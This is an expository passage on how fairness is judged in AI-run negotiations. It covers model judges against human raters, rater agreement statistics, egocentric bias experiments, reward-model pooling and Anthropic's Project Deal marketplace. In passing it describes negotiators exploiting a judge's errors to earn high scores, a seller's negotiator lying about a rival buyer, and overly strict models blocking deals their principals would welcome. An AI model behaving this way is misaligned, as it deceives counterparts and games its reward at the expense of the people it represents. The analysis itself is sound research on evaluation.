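Models also did most of the judging in the MIT negotiation competition. The AI counterparts that filled in the Subjective Value Inventory were copies of GPT-4o-mini, and people filled it in after only 1,550 negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 negotiations rated by people for each negotiator. For 253 negotiators, that would be 25,300, about 16 times as many as the competition had.

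The correlation of 0.54 between human and AI ratings is across individual people, not negotiators, so it does not show that people and AI counterparts would rank the negotiators in the same order.

The AI ratings also seem to depend little on the terms of a deal. In buyer-seller bargains that ended in agreement, they averaged about 5.7 out of 7 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, even though some sides did much better than others. The standard deviation rises above 1.1 when failed bargains are included, so the ratings mostly reflected whether there was a deal. A developer who used them to train the bicycle seller would teach it to reach agreement, but a sale at $60 would get nearly the same rating as one at $72.

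### Where models and people disagree about a fair share

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared models with people on the same questions. The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which 150 people each judged ten divisions of pirate treasure. In each division, four pirates shared ten items, and each item was worth a random amount between $1 and $50 to each pirate. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable. Others chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as a sign that they found it fair. Han and colleagues asked each model the same questions in the same order 150 times. The study measured judgements and did not train a negotiator.

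The divisions met different standards of fairness. In one example, the participant values the whole treasure at $241 and their own share at $58. A share is proportional if it is worth at least a quarter of the total to its owner. This share is not quite proportional, because a quarter of $241 is $60.25. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. This division is not envy-free either, because the participant values another pirate's share at $93.

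Such strict standards are often impossible to meet when the items are indivisible, so theorists also use weaker ones. One requires that adding a single item would bring the share up to a quarter, and almost any item would do that here. Another requires that removing one item from the other pirate's share would end the envy. Removing the $40 diamond would reduce the $93 share to $53. Under a third, the maximin share, the participant must get at least as much as they could guarantee by dividing the treasure into four piles and taking the worst one.

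People and models ranked these standards in much the same order, with envy-freeness at the top and the weaker standards at the bottom. But people accepted about half of the shares that met only a weaker standard, while most models accepted far fewer and the most advanced ones accepted almost none. The table gives the percentage of shares that people and three of the models treated as fair.

| Question | People | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
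|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one's own share visible | 80 | 36 | 33 | 33 |
| All shares visible | 86 | 69 | 14 | 19 |
| "Is your share acceptable?" | 73 | 63 | 25 | 30 |
| "Keep it or swap?" | 31 | 26 | 46 | 26 |

The first two rows cover only the kinds of division that appeared in both conditions. People's answers changed little when they could see the other shares, but the two advanced models became much stricter. The wording of the question had a large effect on people's answers and moved DeepSeek-R1's in the opposite direction.

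The seven models in the main comparison each matched the corresponding person's answers between 55 and 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model, did best, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, matched 61%. These figures partly reflect disagreement among the people. If three people in four accept a share, a model that always accepts it can match only 75% of their answers. Models and people agreed most about very small and very large shares, but people also agreed with one another about those, so a developer hardly needs a judge for them.

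When a swap would benefit both pirates, the models took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

Han and colleagues told the models that they were generous or selfish, but neither persona had a consistent effect on their answers. The generous persona made some models more accepting of shares that met weaker standards, but made others less accepting of envy-free shares. Replacing the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees didn't change the overall pattern either. A developer therefore can't rely on telling a strict model that it is generous to make it judge more like a human rater.

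If a strict judge in the bicycle sale answers yes or no and accepts only an equal split, $64 and $78 both get a reward of 0, and the negotiator has no reason to prefer $64. If the negotiator represents the buyer, it could also turn down $64, a price that most buyers in Fehr and Schmidt's figures would accept. Han and colleagues make the same point about negotiation in general, that a model holding out for a stronger guarantee can block deals its principal would have welcomed.

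They do not claim that the people were right and the models wrong. Someone who prefers formulas might welcome the models' consistency, but a judge that always applies the same rule to prices has little advantage over the rule itself. The stronger argument for a model judge is that it can read messages and judge conduct, but the treasure experiment had no messages. It also asked people, mostly in the United States and Canada, only about their own shares, so outside raters might have agreed with the models more or less often.

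### Correcting a model judge with human answers

The main objection to model judges is that they copy human mistakes or add their own, and training then teaches the negotiator to exploit those mistakes. Adding more model judges may not help much. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), models can make the same errors as each other, so a large panel is worth only a few independent votes.

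Supporters can reply that a developer doesn't have to trust the judge blindly. People can rate a small random sample of the transcripts, and the developer can use their answers to correct the judge:

corrected average = judge's average for all transcripts + (people's average − judge's average) for the sample

Suppose the judge labels 40% of the 10,000 bicycle sales as fair. Raters read 400 of them, at a cost of $1,000, and label 60% as fair. The judge labels 38% of the same 400 as fair, so it is 22 percentage points too strict. Adding those 22 points to the judge's 40% gives a corrected average of 62% for all 10,000 sales.

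This correction removes the judge's bias on average, but it helps only if the judge usually agrees with people. If the two disagree on 39% of the sample, as people and GPT-5.6-Terra did about the treasure, the corrected figure has a typical random error of about 3 points. The 400 human answers alone would have a typical error of about 2.5 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. If the judge and people disagree on only 10% of the sample, the corrected figure's typical error falls to about 1.6 points. Without a judge, the developer would have to pay people to read about 900 transcripts to get the same precision.

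A corrected average can help a developer choose between finished versions of a negotiator, but it can't fix a training signal, because adding 22 points to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. To fix the signal, the developer has to find out where the judge is wrong. For instance, it may be too strict at $64 but right at $78.

One way to do this is to give the judge examples of human answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes model judges that label comparisons for training reward models. Before labelling a new comparison, each judge receives nearly the same guidelines as the project's human annotators and up to eight labelled comparisons from a trusted set.

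Another way is to train the judge on human answers, but Han and colleagues had little success with this. After training on the treasure answers, Phi-4 mostly learned to repeat the most common human answer, whether or not the share was fair. Another model, Gemma, became less accurate on the questions about swapping, with a drop of more than 40%. Han and colleagues blame the small amount of human data, and do not conclude that such training can never work. Teaching a model which shares people find fair took more than the roughly 1,500 answers they had, probably in part because the people themselves disagreed, while GPT-3 could learn what "stubborn" meant from three examples because the word has a fairly clear meaning.

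The developer can also let the model judge the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a finding that models could replace 9 to 33% of human annotation work in software engineering in this way, without significantly changing how well annotators agreed. For the bicycle transcripts, that would save between $2,250 and $8,250 of the $25,000, before subtracting the model's fees, but people would still do most of the judging.

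All these corrections depend on the human answers coming from people. An online worker can paste a transcript into a language model and submit its answer, and the developer then compares one model with another. Han and colleagues think this is unlikely in their data, which date from spring 2024 and come from screened workers who had passed checks against bots. Human answers also can't correct mistakes that the raters share with the judge, such as believing a lie about a rival buyer.

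A developer who accepts these risks could combine the methods. GPT-5.2 Pro could judge all 10,000 transcripts for about $3,600, and people could read 400 random ones for $1,000 and the 500 most unfamiliar ones for $1,250. The total is $5,850, less than a quarter of the original budget. The human judgements of the random transcripts would show how far the model's average is off, and those of the unfamiliar ones would show how it handles new tactics. Using the unfamiliar ones to correct the average would distort it, because they are not typical sales. The developer would also have to pay people to read new samples as training continued, since the negotiator may learn ways to get high scores from the model that did not appear in the first 10,000 transcripts.

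## Do raters agree with one another and with themselves?

People's answers about 400 bicycle sales are useful for correcting a model judge only if other people would have given similar answers. If raters disagree with one another, or with their own answers a week later, a reward model may learn a mixture of views that no rater holds.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read the same 100 transcripts and label each one fair or unfair. They give the same label to 80 of them, which sounds good. But each rater calls 80 of the 100 sales fair. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both say "fair" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "unfair" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% of the sales without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, allows for this:

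kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example both raters call 70 sales fair, both call 10 unfair, and they split on the other 20. Of the 30 sales that at least one rater called unfair, only 10 were called unfair by both. A negotiator has to learn what to avoid from these 30 sales, so the kappa of 0.375 describes the training data better than the 80% agreement does. If each rater had called half of the sales fair, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

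Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, even when some of them skip cases:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It is about 0.38 for the two raters above. Alpha can also account for how far apart two ratings are. One common version squares the difference, so on a seven-point scale a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 7 counts as 36. The agreement figures for the message labels in the campsite negotiations were alphas. To measure test-retest consistency, researchers give raters the same cases twice and count how often each rater's answers match.

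*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the people whose comparisons trained OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time when judging the general quality of answers. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, that is a kappa of about 0.45.

Most of the AI bargaining studies described so far have no comparable figure for fairness. In the work of Shea and Yu, of Chawla and colleagues, and in the human round of the 2025 negotiation competition, each person rated only conversations they had taken part in. No two people judged the same case from the same position, so nobody can calculate how far they agreed. Raters in the 2026 study by Oh and colleagues compared transcripts, but not for fairness. The best evidence about fairness comes from people bargaining with other people, and most of it is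 older than language models.

### Two sides with the same facts

In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had 42 business students negotiate wages at a small steel company, half for the union and half for management. Both sides read the same five-page description. Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down the wage a neutral third party would consider fair. Their grades depended on the deal they reached, not on this answer, so they had nothing to gain by skewing it. The union side's answers averaged $10.61 and the management side's averaged $10.46.

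The average gap of 15 cents between the two sides' ideas of a fair wage was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to the company. If a pair couldn't agree within two rounds of offers, a strike began that cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer in pairs whose ideas of a fair wage were further apart. In Thompson and Loewenstein's linear fit, a 15-cent gap adds about two days to a strike.

In a second experiment, 180 people bargained in pairs over teachers' salaries, with one person representing the union and the other the school board. Half of the pairs named a fair salary before bargaining and half afterwards.

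| When people named a fair salary | Teachers | Board | Gap | Correlation of gap with length of strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before bargaining | $25,250 | $24,895 | $355 | 0.50 |
| After bargaining | $25,154 | $24,984 | $170 | 0.07 |

The gap was half as large afterwards. People may have come to understand the other side, or they may have adjusted their idea of fairness to the salary they had just accepted. Either way, a developer who asks the bicycle buyer and seller for ratings only after the sale will probably underestimate how much they disagreed at the start.

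Extra information widened the disagreement. Some pairs also read a page of recent history, which included cuts to the teachers' support staff and concessions by the board. Twenty-eight readers with no role in the dispute found the page balanced on average, yet teachers who had read it put the fair salary about $150 higher than teachers who had not. Of the pairs with the history, 22% settled on the even split of $25,000, compared with 43% of those without it. When Thompson and Loewenstein later asked participants what they remembered, the average participant recalled 4.2 facts that favoured their own side and 3.5 that favoured the other.

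Facts can divide people by introducing additional standards of fairness. Thompson and Loewenstein describe an older experiment in which two players had to divide 100 lottery tickets. One player could win $20 and the other only $5. They could split the tickets equally, or give the $5 player 80 so that both had the same expected winnings. The $20 player argued for the first division and the $5 player for the second, and negotiations failed more often when the $5 player knew both prizes. A bicycle seller who learns that similar bicycles go for $65 will likewise quote that figure, while the buyer will insist on $60 because it splits the surplus. Gächter and Riedl argue that past entitlements also act as a "moral property right" that influences negotiators whatever their legal rights, so a seller who once turned down $75 may feel entitled to that price.

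Courtesy seems to reduce the gap. In the first of three studies in *Effects of Interactional Justice on Egocentric Bias in Resource Allocation Decisions*, negotiators whom the other side treated fairly in person showed less bias in their own favour and settled sooner. Courtesy could therefore help prevent failed deals, but a polite negotiator could also get the buyer to regard a smaller share as fair. The buyer's rating would then reward the politeness and the $72 price together.

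### Learning one's side after reading the case

Pairs who disagreed more about what was fair had longer strikes, but biased judgements may not have been the cause. Combative people might both exaggerate what is fair and refuse to settle. A series of experiments with a traffic accident case tried to separate these two explanations.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes, describes the set-up. A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. Two people take the roles of plaintiff and defendant and read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. Each predicts what a judge awarded and says what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. They then have 30 minutes to settle, and pay legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they fail, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

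The first of these experiments, in 1993, involved 160 students. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than the defendants did. Their figure for a fair settlement was $17,709 higher, a gap of more than half of the judge's actual award. Pairs with larger gaps took longer to settle and more often failed to reach a settlement.

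Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, then varied when people learned their role. Some learned it before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making both judgements, just before bargaining. In the first condition, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. Combative people were equally likely to be in either condition, so they can't explain the difference. Autor adds that once the researchers accounted for the two sides' differing judgements, the order no longer seemed to matter, which suggests that the failures to settle came from those judgements.

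The size of that effect is doubtful. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People again settled less often when they knew their role before reading, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. They still call the replication successful, because the direction was the same and people's self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect.

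The evidence for the bias itself is broader, because *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports it in a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where professionals negotiated over real stakes.

People don't lose their self-serving bias when they learn about it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, mention an earlier test in which people warned about the bias expected it in the other side but thought themselves immune. In their own experiment, they gave 98 business students the same accident case and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own side before predicting the award. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

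The figures are for predictions of a judge's award, not opinions about fairness, so that may not be a remedy for biased raters. Stark and Milyavsky measured both by asking 468 law students to act as a lawyer for one of the parties in a version of the case with slightly larger sums. The table shows how much higher the plaintiff's lawyers' figures were.

| | Predicted award | Fair settlement |
|---|---|---|
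| No list of weaknesses | $8,172 higher | $16,351 higher |
| After listing weaknesses | $3,065 lower | $15,684 higher |

Listing weaknesses removed the bias from the predictions but barely changed the judgements of fairness. People have a reason to correct a prediction because it can turn out to be wrong, whereas no ruling will show that a lawyer's view of fairness is mistaken. For a developer, this means that a seller who considers the buyer's position may predict the buyer's reaction better and still call $72 fair.

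In the same data, taking sides explains only a small part of the disagreement. Among students who had read the same pages and represented the same party, judgements of a fair settlement had a standard deviation of about $33,600, twice the gap between the parties. At that ratio, a student's role accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

### Raters from different places

Some of the remaining variation depends on where people live. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports on ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The average offer ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused these low offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders refused offers of more than half, which neither a desire for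 money nor envy of the proposer's share explains. The researchers link these refusals to local customs in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation.

Differences between industrial countries are smaller. Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled results from the ultimatum game and found that responders' behaviour differed between regions of the world but proposers' did not. Standard classifications of national culture explained almost none of the regional differences, so a developer can't rely on them to predict a country's fairness standard.

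Four studies in *Culture and Egocentric Perceptions of Fairness in Conflict and Negotiation* supported the idea that people judging fairness favour themselves less in collectivistic cultures such as Japan than in individualistic ones. The gap between buyers' and sellers' ratings may therefore be narrower in Tokyo than in Chicago, even if outside raters in the two cities agree on the fair price.

If a developer recruits every rater from one online marketplace, the raters may agree well with one another, but the resulting kappa won't measure whether buyers elsewhere would agree with them.

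### The same person on ten occasions

People can also disagree with themselves. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this outside bargaining by asking participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics so that participants would be less likely to notice the repetition and copy an earlier answer.

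Stability here is the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often. The table gives the results for two of the easy pairs and all three controversial pairs in the larger of the two experiments, which had 82 participants.

| Pair | Split between the two patients | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99 to 1 | 99.0% |
| Easy | 99.7 to 0.3 | 99.6% |
| Controversial | 63 to 37 | 85.8% |
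| Controversial | 53 to 47 | 86.4% |
| Controversial | 72 to 28 | 87.9% |

A stability of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin each of the 20 times a pair appeared would average about 59%. If a person picks one patient 86% of the time, two of their answers will match only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

Accidental clicks don't explain the changes, since participants had to confirm every choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They changed their answers between sessions more often on pairs they found difficult and, to a lesser extent, on pairs that took them longer. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to each person's choices and found that models based on different sessions predicted different choices. Some people may have been weighing the patients' characteristics differently from day to day.

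Judgements of bargaining could be more or less stable than answers to the kidney questions. A kidney question is a tidy list that takes under ten seconds, while a bicycle sale takes minutes to read and the rater must decide which messages matter, which could make judgements less stable. But many sales are easy to judge, and people hardly ever changed their minds about easy pairs in the kidney questions. A developer should expect inconsistent judgements mainly around the price at which opinions divide.

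### Noise and different standards

The kidney answers also show how to tell wavering from real disagreement. In the pair with the 53 to 47 split, one patient would gain 20 years of life from the transplant. The other would gain 10 but had an elderly dependant and had waited longer. Average stability was 86%, and two answers from the same person matched at least 76% of the time, while answers from two different people matched about 50%. If everybody had been equally torn, two answers from the same person would also have matched only about half the time. Most participants kept largely to one view, but they were split about evenly over which patient to choose.

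Additional raters solve the first problem well. Suppose a sale really is unfair by a standard that all raters share, and each rater recognises this 70% of the time. If three of them judge independently and the majority decides, the chance of the right answer is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

or 78%. With five raters it rises to 84%. This requires their mistakes to be independent, which fails when a lie in the transcript has fooled all of them.

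Taking the majority vote of a larger panel doesn't settle disagreement when raters hold different standards. Suppose 60% of raters think the fair price is $60, which splits the surplus, and 40% think it is the going price of $65. A panel of three will choose $60 about 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. Large panels almost always return the same verdict, so a developer who compares them will see excellent agreement. But 40% of raters still think that verdict is wrong, and they are no more mistaken than the majority.

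### Two camps in one reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when a developer pools all comparisons to train one reward model. They proved that when raters differ in ways the model's inputs don't record, standard training ranks the options by Borda count rather than majority vote. The Borda count scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

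Suppose each of ten raters compares every pair of three truthful sales, at $60, $65 and $69. Six raters favour the equal split and four favour the going price, and each prefers the price closest to their own standard. The six therefore rank the sales $60, $65, $69. The four rank them $65, $69, $60, because $69 is $4 away from the going price and $60 is $5 away.

| Sale | Votes when compared with $60 | Votes when compared with $65 | Votes when compared with $69 | Total |
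|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $65 | 4 | | 10 | 14 |
| $69 | 4 | 0 | | 4 |

The $60 sale beats each of the others by six votes to four, so the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine used to choose among drafts, would select it. The reward model ranks $65 first because it gives each sale a single score, and the unanimous votes for $65 over $69 raise the score for $65. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the fitted scores give a 58% probability that a rater prefers $65 to $60, although only 40% of the raters did.

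The developer did not choose to compromise, although one could defend $65 as a compromise because nobody ranks it last. The result depends on which sales the raters happened to see. Without the $69 sale, $60 wins. A developer can thus change the price the negotiator learns by adding examples that no rater would have put first.

### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is a rubric, a written list of criteria that every rater applies. If the rubric defines a fair price as an equal split, raters will agree almost perfectly, but only because they are applying a formula. Vaguer guidance seems to do little to reduce disagreement. Thompson and Loewenstein asked for the view of a neutral third party and still found a gap between the sides. Stark and Milyavsky left the reference to a neutral third party out of the accident case, and the gap they found, relative to the spread of answers, was about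 as large as in the 1993 experiment that had included it.

Rubrics are more useful for judging conduct. Raters who know the facts can determine whether the seller's negotiator invented a rival buyer, even if they disagree about what makes a price fair. The campsite researchers agreed more when labelling appeals to fairness than when labelling empathy, probably because appeals to fairness are easier to recognise in the text. A rubric could ask several factual questions about conduct and leave the overall judgement to the rater.

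Using raters who have no side removes one known bias, and there is little reason not to when the signal is supposed to represent both parties. The accident case suggests that this will only partly reduce disagreement, since taking away the lawyers' roles would remove a gap of $16,351 but leave most of the $33,600 spread. A developer that needs the views of buyers and sellers themselves could have them judge some sales before telling them which side they will take, as in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, though the replication suggests the benefit would be modest.

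Asking raters to judge the same item more than once lets the developer measure the noise in their answers and reduce it. If a rater gives their usual answer 86% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers matches their usual view about 95% of the time. Collecting three answers for every transcript would triple the cost, which is excessive, but repeating one transcript in ten adds only 10%.

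Many developers use repeated items to exclude inconsistent raters, as Bakker and colleagues did for their group statements. This catches people who click at random, but it can also remove conscientious raters, since people waver most over difficult questions. The remaining data then make people look more decided than they are. Asking raters only about the cases on which the reward model is least certain creates a related problem, because people may waver on those cases too. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the benefit of choosing questions this way depends on how much people's answers vary.

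The last remedy is to train a separate model to predict each group's judgements, rather than assume that all raters share one standard. In the example with ten raters, one model would rank $60 first and the other $65, each matching its own group's judgements. Bakker and colleagues went further and predicted each individual's agreement from a written opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that predicts a range of scores for each option. A wide range indicates that a single score would hide something, such as a division between raters.

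Separate models need more data, since 10,000 comparisons spread over 20 groups leave 500 for each. Someone must also define the groups, and nationality may be a poor guide when people in the same country, given the same role and the same 27 pages, differ as widely as the law students did. Grouping raters by their answers avoids this problem, but a new buyer hasn't answered anything yet. The negotiator still has to name one price when the buyer thinks $60 is fair and the seller thinks $65 is. The developer can use separate models to measure this conflict, but still has to choose how to resolve it, as with the choice of α in the formulas for group scores.

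### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could measure all of this directly for about $12,500, assuming five minutes a transcript and $10 an hour. They would prepare 200 bicycle sales that vary in price and in the negotiator's conduct, and recruit 300 raters in three or four countries. A third of the raters would take the buyer's side, a third the seller's, and a third neither. Every rater would see both limits and which statements were true, so that missing information would not be mistaken for disagreement. They would also all read the same account of how the researchers would use their answers, in case that affects how they answer.

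Each rater would judge 20 sales before learning their side and 20 afterwards. The raters without a side would judge the same 40 with no announcement in between, to show how much practice alone changes people's answers. Two weeks later, everyone would judge ten of the second 20 again. Each sale would have about 60 raters, enough to divide the disagreement into four parts: changes in one person's judgement of the same sale, differences between people in the same position, differences between the sides, and differences between countries.

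That would show how far people agree, but a developer also needs to know whether the disagreement harms training. The researchers could train three negotiators that differ only in their reward: one on the pooled comparisons of raters who took neither side, one on separate predictions for each group, and one on the equal-split formula. New raters from every group would then compare the resulting sales without knowing which negotiator produced them. If every group preferred the pooled negotiator's sales to the formula's, the disagreement would matter little. If only raters who shared the largest group's standard preferred them, the developer would need the separate predictions. If no group could tell the sales of either the pooled or the separate-prediction negotiator from the formula's, the money for human judgements of price would be better spent on judgements of conduct.

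## Can raters tell when a deal was unfair?

If sixty raters all believe the bicycle seller's story about a rival buyer, they will agree that the sale was fair, and will probably say so again two weeks later. Agreement and consistency therefore can't show that raters are right. When most raters make a mistake in the same direction (a shared error), hiring more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

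Raters are likely to make the same errors when judging bargaining because most of them are missing the same facts. To find out how much this matters, researchers need deals where they know which party did worse and can ask the parties whether they noticed.

### A marketplace with two grades of negotiator

*Project Deal*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, comes closest to such a test. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees in its San Francisco office $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed them about their goods, their prices and how they wanted it to bargain. Their AI negotiators then traded with one another on Slack and closed deals without consulting anybody. Afterwards the employees brought in and exchanged the real goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

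Four copies of this market ran in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every negotiator ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the markets differed or which one would decide who got the goods. The deciding market was one of the two all-Opus markets, and its negotiators made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

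The table compares Opus with Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Selling price of 44 items that each model sold once in the mixed markets | $3.64 higher | 1.1% |
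| Selling price, all four markets | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Buying price, all four markets | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |

The last two rows estimate Opus's effect on the price of the same item. Added together, they imply that an item cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, compared with a median price of $12. The researchers assigned the models at random, but which sales took place was not random. They acknowledge that the figures may overstate Opus's effect on prices if it was better at finding keen buyers or cheap sellers.

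Haiku sold one of the goods, a broken folding bicycle, for $38, while Opus sold the same bicycle for the same owner to the same buyer for $65.

Participants then saw their results from all four markets and answered a survey, still without knowing which market was real. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Participants also ranked the four bundles of things they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle.

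Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model got worse deals but did not seem to notice. It added that it had not designed the experiment to examine this closely. It used the ratings to evaluate the negotiators, not to train them.

### What an average of 4 can hide

The fairness ratings have the same problem as the price question in the rating task for the $72 sale. The best answer is in the middle of the scale, so averaging the ratings cancels out opposite complaints. Five ratings of 2 and five of 6 average 4, the same as ten ratings of 4.

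It also matters whom the two ends of the scale referred to, which Anthropic's main account of the experiment does not specify. Suppose a participant with Haiku makes two purchases and two sales, comes off worse in all four, and notices each time. A participant with Opus comes off better in four deals and also notices each time. Their answers depend on the scale as follows.

| Meaning of 1 and 7 | Haiku user's four ratings | Average | Opus user's four ratings | Average |
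|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair to the buyer, unfair to the seller | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Unfair to me, unfair to the other side | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

On the first scale, averages of 4.05 and 4.06 could occur even if everyone noticed the unfairness, but on the second they would be good evidence that people saw no difference on average. Separate averages for purchases and sales would remove this ambiguity on the first scale. On either scale, the average distance from 4 would show whether opposite complaints had cancelled out.

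The survey also asked how satisfied people were with each deal, with higher scores meaning greater satisfaction. Opus users scored 0.217 points higher out of 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. Based on Anthropic's reported p-value of 0.38, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 points in Haiku's favour to 0.7 in Opus's. The satisfaction scores therefore don't show that people noticed unfairness, but they don't rule out a modest effect.

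The rankings are similarly inconclusive. If all 28 people had tossed a coin, the probability of 17 or more preferring the same model would be

2 × [C(28,17) + C(28,18) + … + C(28,28)] / 2²⁸ = 0.345

where C(28,17) is the number of ways to choose 17 people from 28. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would thus occur in about a third of such experiments. The split would have to reach 20 to 8 before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. But if two thirds of people really did prefer what Opus got them, a group of 28 would reach 20 to 8 only 38% of the time. The experiment was too small to tell a population that noticed nothing from one in which most people noticed.

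The bundles differed in their contents as well as their prices, so some participants may have preferred a Haiku bundle because it contained a better book. Some answers were also missing. Of the 69 participants, 61 reached the ranking questions and 52 finished the survey. People who resented their deals may have been more likely to give up, or more eager to complain.

Alternatively, participants may have seen the deals accurately and judged them fair because they were fair. A price difference of $2.68 turns an equal split of a $40 surplus into a split of about 57% to 43%, which few people would call unjust. If the surplus is only $6, the same difference leaves one side with about 95% of it. The average price difference does not show which case was typical.

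The folding bicycle shows why raters can't judge fairness from the prices alone. The buyer's negotiator had said it could pay up to $100 for the right bicycle. If that was the buyer's limit and the seller's was $30, then $65 splits the surplus equally and $38 is a bargain for the buyer. But if the buyer would have paid no more than $46 for a broken bicycle, $38 is the equal split and $65 is a bad purchase.

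A stronger complaint is that some people had a weaker representative and nobody told them. A participant could accept every price and still object to this set-up, but in the survey participants were asked whether each deal was fair.

*Project Deal* is therefore reasonable evidence that people can overlook a small advantage, but weak evidence that they would overlook a large one. Small advantages still matter to a developer. One buyer may hardly miss $2.68, but over 10,000 sales it comes to $26,800, and training on ratings that do not reflect the difference would not discourage a negotiator from taking it.

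### Manners as a substitute for missing facts

The messages in a $72 sale can be identical whether the seller's lowest acceptable price was $64, which makes the deal an equal split, or $40. Neither the buyer nor a hundred outside raters reading the transcript can then tell which it was.

Raters also rarely know what else was available, because a principal sees the deal their negotiator made but not the ones it passed up. *Project Swap*, a book exchange that Anthropic reported in September 2026, shows how much a principal can miss. Participants in six offices each ranked ten books, which makes 45 pairs. Negotiators' rankings matched their principals' on 61% of pairs, so a typical negotiator had about 27 in the right order and 18 in the wrong order. It could trade politely and competently towards a book that its principal wanted less than another one on the same trading floor.

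Anthropic compared models and instructions by repeating every trading floor dozens of times without the participants. Its finding that the model mattered more than the instructions is therefore based on calculated scores, and nobody judged whether the trades were fair. A person's own ranking is still a useful check on a fairness rating, because it measures what the person wanted rather than how pleasant the conversation was.

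People are good at spotting mistakes when they have the evidence. In *Project Deal*, one participant's negotiator bought him the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake he could easily notice. Style is just as easy to check. An employee, Rowan, asked for a negotiator that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it announced its listings with "Yeehaw!" and tipped its hat. Rowan could confirm the style from the messages, but not the lowest price the seller of the bicycle would have accepted.

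Other participants asked for hard bargaining, and one told their negotiator to lowball at first. These instructions made no detectable difference to the results. Buyers with aggressive negotiators paid an estimated $0.56 more per item, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Sellers with aggressive negotiators got about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. A principal who read the tough messages would have had good reason to think the toughness was making money. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues found a similar gap between how effective their negotiators seemed and how well they did.

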